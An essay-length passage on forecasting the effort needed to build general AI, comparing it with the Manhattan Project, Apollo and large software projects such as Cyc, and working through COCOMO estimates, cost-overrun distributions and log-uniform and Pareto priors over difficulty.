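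In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, Ajeya Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's (2022) summary, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and, separately, how much anyone would spend on it. Her date is the year when the falling cost of the computation falls to the level of the rising budget.

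She based her estimates of the computation mostly on biology and did not use the Manhattan Project. They ranged from 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, to 10⁴¹, roughly what all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Three estimates based on training a neural network as large as the brain gave 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than anyone could pay.

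National projects are useful only for estimating the budget. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP, then grow with the economy. By 2040 somebody might be spending around $100 billion on one system. Alexander compared this with the Manhattan Project, on which the United States spent about 0.5% of GDP a year, and thought it wasn't absurd.

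Her budget ceiling affects the date but not the effort required. Alexander, who thought 1% was too high, cut it to 0.1% and changed several of her other assumptions, which moved the median date from 2052 to about 2065.

### How much computation a national project could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what such a budget would buy. They work with Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They assumed that the US government starts the project, pools private companies' computing power, and spends as large a share of GDP as the earlier programmes did at their peaks. For the Manhattan Project, that share is 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year. For Apollo, they used 0.8%, or $244 billion, which is higher than Stine's figure because it covers all of NASA.

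Their main calculation used the larger budget:

- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
- Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at first, and 30% more each year.
- Training lasts 100 days, and the chips run at 40% of their full speed.
- Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed.

Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, Berg and Ho also extended the trend in sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. If the project took over most of the AI hardware in the country, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading chip of 2023, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and about 500 times the largest training run when they wrote.

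The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think a determined government could supply it, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. Epoch had earlier expected training runs of about this size by 2030 without a national project, so the project would save about two years. Pooling existing computers under one organisation would save about one year, even without much other help.

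They do not predict that any of this will happen. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could both start a national project and cut off its supply of hardware. They also expect delays that money can't remove, because engineers have to test each large increase in scale before trying the next. Those tests belong to S in the formula above.

The calculation starts from a budget, so it can't show whether 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be enough for general AI. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years, a reduction of 5 to 11 times between 2020 and 2027. Her estimate of 10³⁰ operations would fall to between 1 and 2 × 10²⁹, which the national project could just afford. But her estimate of 10³³ would still be about 400 to 1,000 times more than it could buy. A government that spent as much as it did on Apollo could succeed easily or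 fall far short, depending on how much computation general AI requires, and neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project provides any evidence about that.

### What historians say about the bomb

Some historians and philosophers of science think the bomb was too unusual to be a model for AI. Martin and Halina's main objection, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), is that physicists had done the hard science before the project began. In 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the principles of fission, and had to add very little to it. AI researchers, they wrote, did not understand the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines. A crash programme in such a field is a much riskier investment.

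The Soviet bomb project supports their account of where the effort went. Soviet spies had penetrated the American project deeply, and after August 1945 everyone knew that a bomb would work. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project also took about 600,000 people. If most of the work had been discovery, the Soviets should have needed far fewer people, because they had stolen the discoveries.

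Levin and Maas accept this objection as a description of AI in 2020, but reply that it need not stay true, since nuclear physics also had a time before its runway. This is a good reply about timing, but it narrows what the comparison can estimate. D for the bomb, counted from the first experiments on atoms, includes all that earlier physics, while the 190,000 person-years cover only the last stage. So the Manhattan Project can at best suggest the size of the final stage of general AI. If researchers are not yet on the runway, reaching it will take additional work, and the comparison puts no limit on how much.

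Martin and Halina also object that the bomb had a clearly defined goal. Everyone on the project knew after the first test that the bomb had worked, whereas general AI has no agreed test. Stine's history gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Between 1974 and 2008 the US government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology, more than the $98 billion she gives for Apollo, and most people regard the results as less successful. She points out that the energy programmes aimed for a diversity of energy sources, commercial success and protection of the environment, and that these goals could conflict.

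Stine also notes that the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to sell. General AI looks more like energy, which has to compete on price, at least if AI must do people's work at no greater cost than they do. A machine that matched a good accountant but cost $10,000 an hour would be a major scientific achievement, but it would fail commercially.

The runway idea doesn't really answer the objection about goals, because Levin and Maas agree that a sprint needs a research goal about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the Moon. A project could pick a measurable substitute, such as doing every task in a list of occupations, but people might then disagree about whether it had built general AI or only met its target.

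Martin and Halina's other objections are about politics and organisation. War and the flight of scientists from Europe brought an unusual number of experts together for the Manhattan Project, fear of a German bomb kept them working towards the same goal, and a wealthy state paid whatever it cost. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly work for competing companies. Levin and Maas reply that a government could secretly support those companies without moving anyone to a remote laboratory, and that fear of a rival state could create the urgency. These objections have more to do with whether a national project would happen, and how fast it would go, than with how much work general AI needs.

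Even when a project is ready to start, planners can be badly wrong about its size. In December 1942 the government's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million. As Wellerstein (2013) notes in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, it cost five times that, and secrecy helped to hide the overrun from Congress. Stine gives an original estimate of $148 million, which was too low by a factor of about 15. The bomb's planners knew the physics, had a clear goal and could list the main sub-problems, and planners of a general AI project are unlikely to know as much.

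Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Many companies built it piece by piece, with a lot of disagreement about its form, which seems closer to how AI has developed so far. The comparison doesn't much help a forecaster who wants a number, because a grid has no obvious completion date or single budget.

### Two AI programmes that started too early

Governments have tried this approach to AI before. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993 at about $100 million a year. It treated machine intelligence as one large problem with connected parts, from chips up to software that could see and reason. It also wanted military demonstrations, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. The vehicle could follow roads at low speed, but the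 programme produced nothing like general intelligence, and in its later years DARPA shifted much of its attention to faster computers.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million on it over ten years. The ministry wanted a new kind of computer that used many processors at once to reason logically from large stores of knowledge, and it hoped that such machines would eventually converse and translate. The researchers built working parallel computers and the software to run on them. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few companies wanted the special ones, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

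Levin and Maas describe Strategic Computing as an attempt at what people now call AGI, and think DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. Strategic Computing and the Japanese project both had a plan that divided the problem into parts, which is the first of Levin and Maas's six signs. So a plan is not enough if some of the parts are wrong or missing. The Japanese project also relied heavily on one approach, logic programming, while the Manhattan Project had funded several.

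These programmes were far too small to count as failed Manhattan Projects, though. US GDP averaged about $5 trillion a year in that period, so $100 million was 0.002% of GDP, or one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. The Japanese programme was similarly small for its economy. Their failure is evidence only about small programmes in the 1980s, and a supporter of the comparison could say that nobody has tried a large one.

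More money would probably not have saved them. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, performed about 1.9 billion operations per second and would have needed about five million years to train GPT-3. At 0.4% of GDP, the United States could have spent $20 billion a year. Ten years of that budget would have bought about 13,000 Cray-2s at about $15 million each, and training GPT-3 on all of them would still have taken about 400 years. DARPA would also have needed to know what to train, which nobody did. This is an example of what Levin and Maas call a problem with a small surface area.

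They add that governments may make the same mistake again. They argue that even if nine sprints out of ten start too early, the tenth is important enough to prepare for. That is fair advice to governments, but it means forecasters would have only fairly weak evidence that general AI was close if a national project were launched.

### Proposals for a new national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made "a Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. It asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. The Commission gave no budget or estimate of the work required. It justified the program by citing a race with China, so it was using the comparison to argue for urgency and money.

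Only Congress could act on the recommendation, and eight months later Berg and Ho still described a national project as something that might never happen. Anthony (2020) had asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* In late October 2025, however, the estimate from 89 forecasters was November 2027.

A month later, President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI systems for research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. It gave the department 270 days, or until August 2026, to try to show a first version working on at least one scientific problem. The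 order itself provided no new money.

The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project much more in its institutions than in its goal. Several of the laboratories involved, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as parts of the bomb project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI. It could succeed completely without producing general AI, so the cost of its success could be unrelated to D.

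## The case that general AI resembles a very large software system

Some people doubt that a few ideas would be enough to build general AI, because they think a mind consists of many separate skills and a great deal of knowledge, most of which somebody has to build piece by piece. If so, general AI might take about as much work as the largest programs, which take thousands of person-years. The comparison with the Manhattan Project works best if general AI needs a few ideas and a lot of hardware.

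### Hanson's many modules

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, is probably the best-known defender of this view. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He thinks people do these tasks by combining mental modules that evolution has refined, much as computers combine modules of software.

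He wrote that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks "probably needs thousands of good modules". Software is fragile, so programmers spend much of their time making new modules that closely resemble old ones but work in slightly different settings. He thinks that in most big systems the overall design matters much less than getting many details right. In his years in the field, he never saw one reasonable design do hugely better than another.

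An obvious objection is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a single underlying ability. Hanson answers that most tasks use many modules, so any two tasks would share some, and scores would be correlated even if the modules varied independently. This is a good answer, but it only shows that the correlation fits his view as well as it fits the rival one.

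Hanson also treats ordinary software as a reference class. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he argued that forecasters should expect AI to advance as software has over the past half-century, unless they have specific reasons to think AI is different. He said that complex systems usually improve through many small changes to their details.

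He does not estimate the difficulty, D. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away but said that people don't have a good sense of how much research it needs. In his review, he also wrote that a single project the size of those that made nuclear weapons and rockets would be too small to out-innovate the rest of the world, which is much harder than reaching human level.

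Hanson expects the whole software industry to build up the modules over time, so the total could be far larger than any one program. Comparing general AI with a single large system is a more moderate version of his view, and has the advantage of giving a numerical estimate. The forecaster first has to guess the program's size. For example, 5,000 modules of 2,000 lines each would make ten million lines of code. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* lists Windows NT 3.1 at 6 million lines in 1993 and Windows Vista at about 50 million in 2007.

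### From lines of code to person-years

In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which estimates effort from the length of a program. Its basic formula is

person-months = a × (thousands of lines)^b

Boehm fitted a and b to the records of past projects. He used separate values for "organic" projects, in which a small team does familiar work, and "embedded" projects, which have to meet tight constraints, as flight software does. "Semi-detached" projects fall in between. For these, a system of ten million lines works out as follows:

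- 10,000^1.12 ≈ 30,200
- 3.0 × 30,200 ≈ 90,600 person-months
- 90,600 ÷ 12 ≈ 7,550 person-years

| Kind of project | a | b | Person-years for ten million lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 3,200 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 7,550 |
| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 18,900 |

The middle estimate equals the labour of about 1,500 theses, or one twenty-fifth of the labour on the Manhattan Project. At $200,000 per person-year, that labour would cost $1.5 billion.

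Because b is above 1, each line takes more work in a larger program. A semi-detached system that is ten times as long takes about 13 times as much work. Most of the extra work goes into making the parts fit together. Programmers have to agree on how the parts exchange data, test them in combination, and repair one part when a change to another breaks it. If the 5,000 modules were unrelated programs, the same formula would give 6.5 person-months for each, or 2,700 person-years in total, a little over a third of the estimate for a single system.

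Coding Horror quotes industry figures from the software estimation writer Steve McConnell that show the same pattern. Average output falls from 3,200 lines per person-year in a system of 10,000 lines to 1,600 in one of ten million. At the lower rate, ten million lines would take 6,250 person-years, which is close to Boehm's middle estimate. But output at that size ranges from 300 to 5,000 lines per person-year, so the total could be anywhere from 2,000 to 33,000 person-years.

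The formula has a decent record on smaller programs. In 2012, John McGowan checked it on Math Blog against 93 NASA projects from 1971 to 1987, and for embedded projects it was usually within a factor of three. The longest program had 980,000 lines and took 4,560 person-months, while the formula gives about 6,700. A program of ten million lines is about ten times as long as any in that test. Other rules give lower estimates even within the tested range. *A Million Lines of Code* (Ganssle, 2008) uses a rule of thumb that puts a million lines at 223 person-years, while the semi-detached formula gives 573.

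The estimate depends most on the guess about module length. If each of the 5,000 modules needed 100,000 lines instead of 2,000, the system would have 500 million lines and take about 600,000 person-years, three times the effort of the Manhattan Project. COCOMO only converts a guess about size into a guess about effort, and the size has to be guessed because nobody has designed the program.

### Why adding people can delay a project

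Even a good estimate of effort can give a bad estimate of the date. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, later estimated that it took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and the system was still late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what programmers now call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this was an oversimplification.

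One reason is that experienced staff have to stop working to train newcomers. Suppose that ten people have three months of work left, or 30 person-months, and their manager adds five more people. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team completes only 15 person-months in that time, and all 15 people then need another month for the rest. They finish in three months, as they would have without the extra staff, and any new mistake or misunderstanding makes them late.

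Communication also makes large projects harder. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Managers can reduce the number of pairs who need to talk by dividing the work into parts with few connections, but someone has to design that division first.

Brooks made this mistake himself. Ten system architects offered to write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people and promised to finish on time. Brooks chose the larger group, which also finished three months late and produced worse specifications. He estimated that this added a year to debugging.

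In the earlier formula for the length of a project, T = S + W/R, the divisible work, W, is fixed. Brooks's experience suggests that W grows with the number of people, R, at least when they join in a hurry. A crash programme to build general AI could therefore take more person-years than a slower one, and might save less time than its planners expect.

### What a heavy tail does to an estimate

Software projects also have a reputation for costing far more than planned. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that private firms and US government agencies finished between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times as much, because a few went enormously over. The worst had a budget of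 $1,500 and cost $425,000.

The large overruns roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding some amount falls as a power of that amount. About 11% of the projects at least doubled in cost. Among these, the fitted curve gives the chance that the final cost exceeds x times the estimate as

(x/2)^−1.3

At x = 10 this is 12%, so a little over 1% of all projects cost more than ten times their estimate. The true share may be higher, since the real projects beyond that point lie above the curve.

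If these numbers apply to the estimate of 7,550 person-years for a ten-million-line system, the median outcome would be 7,550 person-years and the average about 13,600, with roughly one chance in 80 of needing more than 75,000. Under the same distribution, projects that have already spent ten times their budget without finishing will end up costing 43 times their budget on average.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the components of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one can cause a chain of problems in others. They showed in a computer simulation that this dependence could produce a distribution of overruns that includes such extreme cases. If they are right, a project to build a mind from thousands of closely connected modules would be especially prone to large overruns.

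The data probably understate the risk, because they exclude cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms contacted agreed to take part. Most of the projects were also small. The median estimate was $0.7 million, or 3.5 person-years at $200,000 each, which is less work than a thesis takes. But Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found a similar median result for 1,355 public-sector projects that cost $130 million on average. The median project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned.

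Overruns can only be used to correct an existing estimate, so these data show more clearly that relying on a single number is unsafe than how far to adjust it.

### Problems that look larger as people solve them

Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, thinks the full size of some problems becomes clear only gradually. In a 2023 essay on his blog, *Am I Stronger Yet?*, he gave self-driving cars, cancer and general AI as examples. This goes beyond the planning fallacy, because even a careful planner can't list tasks that nobody has run into yet.

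Engineers discover the difficulties of driverless cars in order, because a car that can't handle one doesn't drive far enough to meet the next. It has to stay in its lane before it meets windblown rubbish, and handle rubbish before it meets many fire crews. Newman doubted that anyone had foreseen that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Cancer researchers similarly found drugs that killed cancer cells, then learned that the drugs worked for only some patients, because cancer is many diseases.

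A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people can see N tasks, and that solving each task reveals r new ones of similar size on average. The total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the job is twice as big as it looked. If r is 0.9, the job is ten times as big, so an estimate of 7,550 person-years becomes 75,500. If r stays at 1 or more, the work never ends. Nobody knows r for general AI, and it could fall as researchers learn what kinds of difficulty to expect.

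Some tasks also turn out to be easier than they looked. Newman noted that people once expected a computer to need general intelligence to play chess, and that GPT-4 passed exams that had seemed to require a lot of reasoning. He took this as a sign that AI might be able to do particular jobs unexpectedly early, even while the whole problem stayed large. He was cautious about the whole problem partly because the language models of 2023 mostly succeeded at short, self-contained tasks. Later models have gone well beyond those. Waymo's driverless taxis have also since become a commercial service in several American cities, which shows that enough work can at least partly solve a problem of this kind.

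### Cyc

The most direct test of the many-skills view is Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He had written two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped finding new ones. He concluded that a machine needs a vast store of common sense, and that people would have to write it down by hand. One of his test passages was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To interpret it, a program needs facts about death and war, and about why a man might mourn his old enemy.

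Lenat's team wrote this knowledge as statements in a logical language, so that the program could combine them to draw conclusions. Lenat compared the work to priming a pump, because he expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading and talking to people, and eventually by running its own experiments.

The first published plan, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, according to Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*. Most articles had one paragraph, and a paragraph took about one person-day. At 250 working days a year, 30,000 articles would take roughly 120 person-years. The team allowed 150, which a staff of 20 could complete in seven and a half years.

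The target soon changed when the team realised that encyclopedias leave out what everybody already knows, which was the knowledge Cyc most needed. By 1991 the expected turning point was about 10 million facts, and IQ.HSE's *Machines with Common Sense* quotes Lenat as saying, "Intelligence is ten million rules." The team also estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes to write, including preparation and debugging. At that rate, ten million rules would take 6,700 person-years, more than 40 times the original plan.

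Cyc grew slowly at first and had 1.5 million assertions in 2001. Lenat hoped then that volunteers on the internet would bring it to 100 million by 2007 and give it as much knowledge as a typical person. It never reached that goal, and Liu estimates from public statements over four decades that the project eventually totaled about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

That is 13 times the labour in the 1985 plan. Fewer than one IT project in 100 overruns by that much, according to the Pareto curve above. The ratio is rough, since the plan covered only the first two stages and the total includes years of work for paying customers. It also understates the failure in one way, because Cyc never reached its original goal.

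Cyc did become a working system. It could store incompatible beliefs in separate contexts, and it had more than 20,000 of these by 2010. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said most of what was left to add was in specialist fields. A partner company was using it with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a question in ordinary English, and the system was meant to give the reasoning behind each match.

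But Liu found no sign that Cyc could learn by itself as Lenat had hoped. It never performed on public benchmarks, and ordinary databases and expert systems (programs that apply rules from human specialists) could also handle its known commercial uses. Entering knowledge stayed difficult, and a trained specialist could need several minutes just to choose the right context for a new statement.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, but thinks Cyc showed that logic alone is not enough. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls Cyc awesome in scope and unwieldy in implementation, and thinks its secrecy was the biggest problem for academics. Even after Cyc, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, want to build a new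 resource of this kind.

Cyc is decent evidence that 2,000 person-years of handwritten rules do not produce general AI, and weaker evidence that 20,000 would also fail. Cyc passed ten million assertions and went on to reach thirty million, but the learning that Lenat expected still didn't start. Many of those assertions may have been simpler than the rules he had in mind, but Cyc could also have lacked something other than more rules.

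### Skills that come from training

The main objection to this comparison is that nobody has to write an AI's skills by hand. Staff at Open Philanthropy raised this with Hanson in 2016. They agreed that a very capable AI might be complicated, but thought a fairly small set of learning algorithms could produce the complexity. Language models have since made this much more plausible. They learned to translate, write programs and answer a wide range of common-sense questions mainly by training on text, without programmers writing a separate module for each skill.

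In *Foom Update*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2022, Hanson accepted that the new systems suggest architecture substantially influences performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. That concession seems too small. In his 2014 review, he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and the breadth of what one design can now learn is strong evidence against that pace.

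The objection greatly reduces the COCOMO estimate, because COCOMO counts only the lines people write, not what a network learns in training. If the learning program has 30,000 lines, which is consistent with Carmack's guess, the semi-detached formula gives 135 person-months, or 11 person-years, which is about one large research grant.

Defenders of the software comparison can reply that the learning program is only a small part of a working system. Engineers also have to write software that collects and cleans the data, keeps thousands of processors running together, recovers when some fail, tests the result and delivers it to users. In 2015, Google engineers led by D. Sculley wrote that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5% learning code, with the rest mostly connecting other software.

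At that proportion, 30,000 lines of learning code would be part of a system of 600,000 lines. The formula then gives about 320 person-years, nearly 30 times as much as for the learning program alone but still far below 7,550. If the reply is right, a lone programmer couldn't easily do everything, but the effort would approach the original estimate only if the surrounding software were much larger than Sculley's proportion implies.

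Preparing data could take as much effort as writing a separate module for each skill. If each of 5,000 skills needed its own examples and tests, and preparing them took one person-year per skill, the total would again exceed 5,000 person-years. If a system can instead learn most skills from existing text, the total stays in the hundreds. Language models have already learned many skills this way, but companies still pay specialists to write examples and grade answers in fields such as medicine and law, which suggests that existing text isn't enough for every skill.

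## The case for treating the size as unknown across several orders of magnitude

People have given reasonable arguments for comparing general AI with projects as small as a thesis and as large as Apollo. Some forecasters conclude that no single project is the right match. They spread probability over the whole range, including sizes well beyond Apollo, and then work out what the lack of success so far implies.

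Forecasts of the date vary just as widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. In it, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. A similar argument applies to estimates of effort.

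### The threshold model

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt set out a simple model of this kind in essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted to know which research to fund when nobody can say how hard the problems are. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can do that for building a superintelligent machine or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers.

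The model treats the difficulty, D, as a fixed but unknown threshold, so any effort below it achieves nothing.

A forecaster who has no idea of the scale of D shouldn't change their beliefs when somebody changes the units. The chance that D lies between 1,000 and 2,000 should therefore be the same whether the unit is a researcher-year or a researcher-month. This requires giving equal probability to each doubling of the effort, which is a log-uniform prior. (A prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence.) It can't cover every possible size, because infinitely many doublings with equal probability would add up to more than 100%. The forecaster has to choose a smallest plausible effort, x, and a largest, y. The chance of success before spending z is then

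log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Doubling z adds log 2 / log(y/x) to the chance of success, wherever z lies within the bounds. But each doubling takes as much work as all the work before it. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds as much chance of success as going from one million to two million, with a thousandth of the work.

Cotton-Barratt uses a flat line to approximate real beliefs. He imagines those beliefs as a smooth curve with one peak, so wide that no tenfold range of effort holds more than about 30% of the probability. In his example, the flat line is rarely off by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the curve, and it is much easier to calculate with.

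### A worked example

Suppose that the bounds are 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. Each tenfold range then has a 25% chance of containing D, and each doubling has a 7.5% chance. Suppose also that researchers have spent 100,000 researcher-years without success, a round number chosen for illustration. The chance of succeeding by that point was ln 100 / ln 10,000, or 50%. The failure rules out the lower half of the range, so the forecaster scales up the rest until it totals 100%:

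- The remaining range is ln(10,000,000/100,000) = ln 100 ≈ 4.61.
- One doubling covers ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of it.
- The next doubling succeeds with probability 0.69/4.61 ≈ 15%.

The lower bound no longer matters, and the answer would be the same if it had been 10 researcher-years. The upper bound still matters:

| Upper bound (researcher-years) | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Median of D | Average of D |
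| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 30% | 320,000 | 390,000 |
| 10 million | 15% | 1 million | 2.1 million |
| 100 million | 10% | 3.2 million | 14 million |
| 1 billion | 7.5% | 10 million | 109 million |

Raising the upper bound a thousandfold cuts the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed by a factor of only four, but raises the median estimate of total effort about 32-fold and the average nearly 280-fold. The model therefore gives a fairly stable estimate of whether the next stretch of work will succeed, but is a poor guide to the size of the whole job.

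The 15% also can't be tied to a date without knowing how fast the total effort grows. If the total grew 10% a year, it would reach the upper bound of 10 million in about 48 years. Estimated at the start, the chance of first succeeding in any given one of those years would be about 2%.

### What Fallenstein and Mennen predicted

Before Cotton-Barratt wrote, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had proposed a Pareto distribution for a related question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper* (2013), quotes them as predicting when AI "will start taxiing to the runway", meaning when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress general AI needs. General AI itself could arrive much later, and their forecast is in years, so it doesn't directly estimate D.

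Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that a wait lasts at least r times as long as it already has is r^−α. A small α means a heavy tail, with a good chance of a very long wait. They gave three grounds for this shape:

- Dimensional analysis, which looks at the units of the quantities involved. If a forecaster knows only how long the wait has been, the chance that it doubles should be the same after six years as after sixty. Call the chance of surviving one doubling s. The chance of surviving two is s² and of surviving three is s³, which is the Pareto formula with s = 2^−α.
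- An unknown rate of success. If every year has the same chance of success but nobody knows what it is, averaging over the possible rates can produce a Pareto distribution. With all rates equally likely at the start, α is 1. This is a relative of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a run of failures.
- Stable distributions, the shapes that sums of many independent quantities tend to settle into. Apart from the normal distribution, they have tails that fall as a power. This suits a wait made up of many steps, a few of which could take extremely long.

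None of these grounds depends on any fact about AI, which is both the appeal of the argument and its weakness.

A machine-written abstract of the paper gives a 13% chance that taxiing starts within 30 years and a 20% chance that it starts in 40 to 90 years. No Pareto distribution produces both numbers. But if α is 1 and 60 years have already passed, the chances are one in three and one in five, so "13%" is probably a misreading of "1/3". If so, the chance under the model that taxiing would start by 2026 was about 18%. It is hard to say whether it has started, because Brockman and Sutton disagree.

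Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should emphasize short-term strategies much more than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. With the numbers above, the median wait is another 60 years, but there is a one-in-seven chance of success in the first ten. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would make that chance less than 1%.

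### Choosing α

Cotton-Barratt applies the Pareto distribution to effort. The next doubling then succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), however much work has already failed:

| α | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Median of D, as a multiple of effort so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.4 |

When α is 1 or less, the average of D is infinite, because the rare enormous values outweigh everything else.

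An α of about 0.235 reproduces the 15% from the worked example, but the two models disagree about the rest of the range. The Pareto distribution leaves a one in three chance that D exceeds 10 million researcher-years, while the log-uniform prior rules this out. The models also differ in how failure changes the forecast. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds rises to 30% after a million researcher-years without success, and to 100% after five million. Continued failure is a poor reason to become certain of success, so forecasters should distrust the log-uniform prior near its upper bound.

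Few people have an intuition about α, but they may have one about orders of magnitude. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022), which deals with how long computer programs run, proves that if someone knows only the average logarithm of the ratio of a quantity to its minimum, the distribution that assumes least beyond that is a Pareto, with 1/α equal to that average. A forecaster who expects D to be one order of magnitude above the effort so far, on average, gets an α of 0.43 and a 26% chance for the next doubling. Expecting two orders of magnitude gives a 14% chance.

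Another common intuition leads to much higher probabilities. Lindy's law holds that the expected remaining life of something like a technology is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of alien technology might last, derives a power law from this assumption. If the expected remaining work equals the work already done, α is 2 and there is a 75% chance that general AI is built within the next doubling of total work, so saying that it will take "about as much work again" is a more confident forecast than it sounds.

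Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from a broad class of solved problems, and mathematics has some of the best records. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* had used only 18 solved problems and left out unsolved ones. Hisano and Sornette found that a constant 1% chance of proof per year fitted slightly better than a power law, though they had too little data to tell the two apart.

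A constant chance of proof per year can fit a Pareto distribution over effort, because effort also grew. The number of conjectures and the world's population both rose by about 2% a year. If the effort on each conjecture grew at the same rate, it doubled about every 35 years, and a conjecture had about a 30% chance of proof with each doubling. This is roughly a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.5. The evidence is weak, because the list probably leaves out many quickly proved conjectures, and famous conjectures may not resemble general AI.

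The same study shows how easily a forecaster can forget to account for past failure. It gives a 41% chance that somebody would settle "P versus NP", the best-known open question in computer science, by 2024. That matches a 1% yearly chance over the 53 years since 1971, when the question was posed. But 41 of those years had already passed without a proof, and at the same yearly rate the remaining 12 give only an 11% chance.

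### Objections to the starting assumptions

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) objects that the choice of a neutral starting point for a forecast is subjective. Someone who knows that a 20-sided die is weighted, but not how, could split their belief evenly between "20" and "not 20", or among all 20 faces. The paper favors the second split and treats AGI similarly, since there are many ways for AGI not to arrive.

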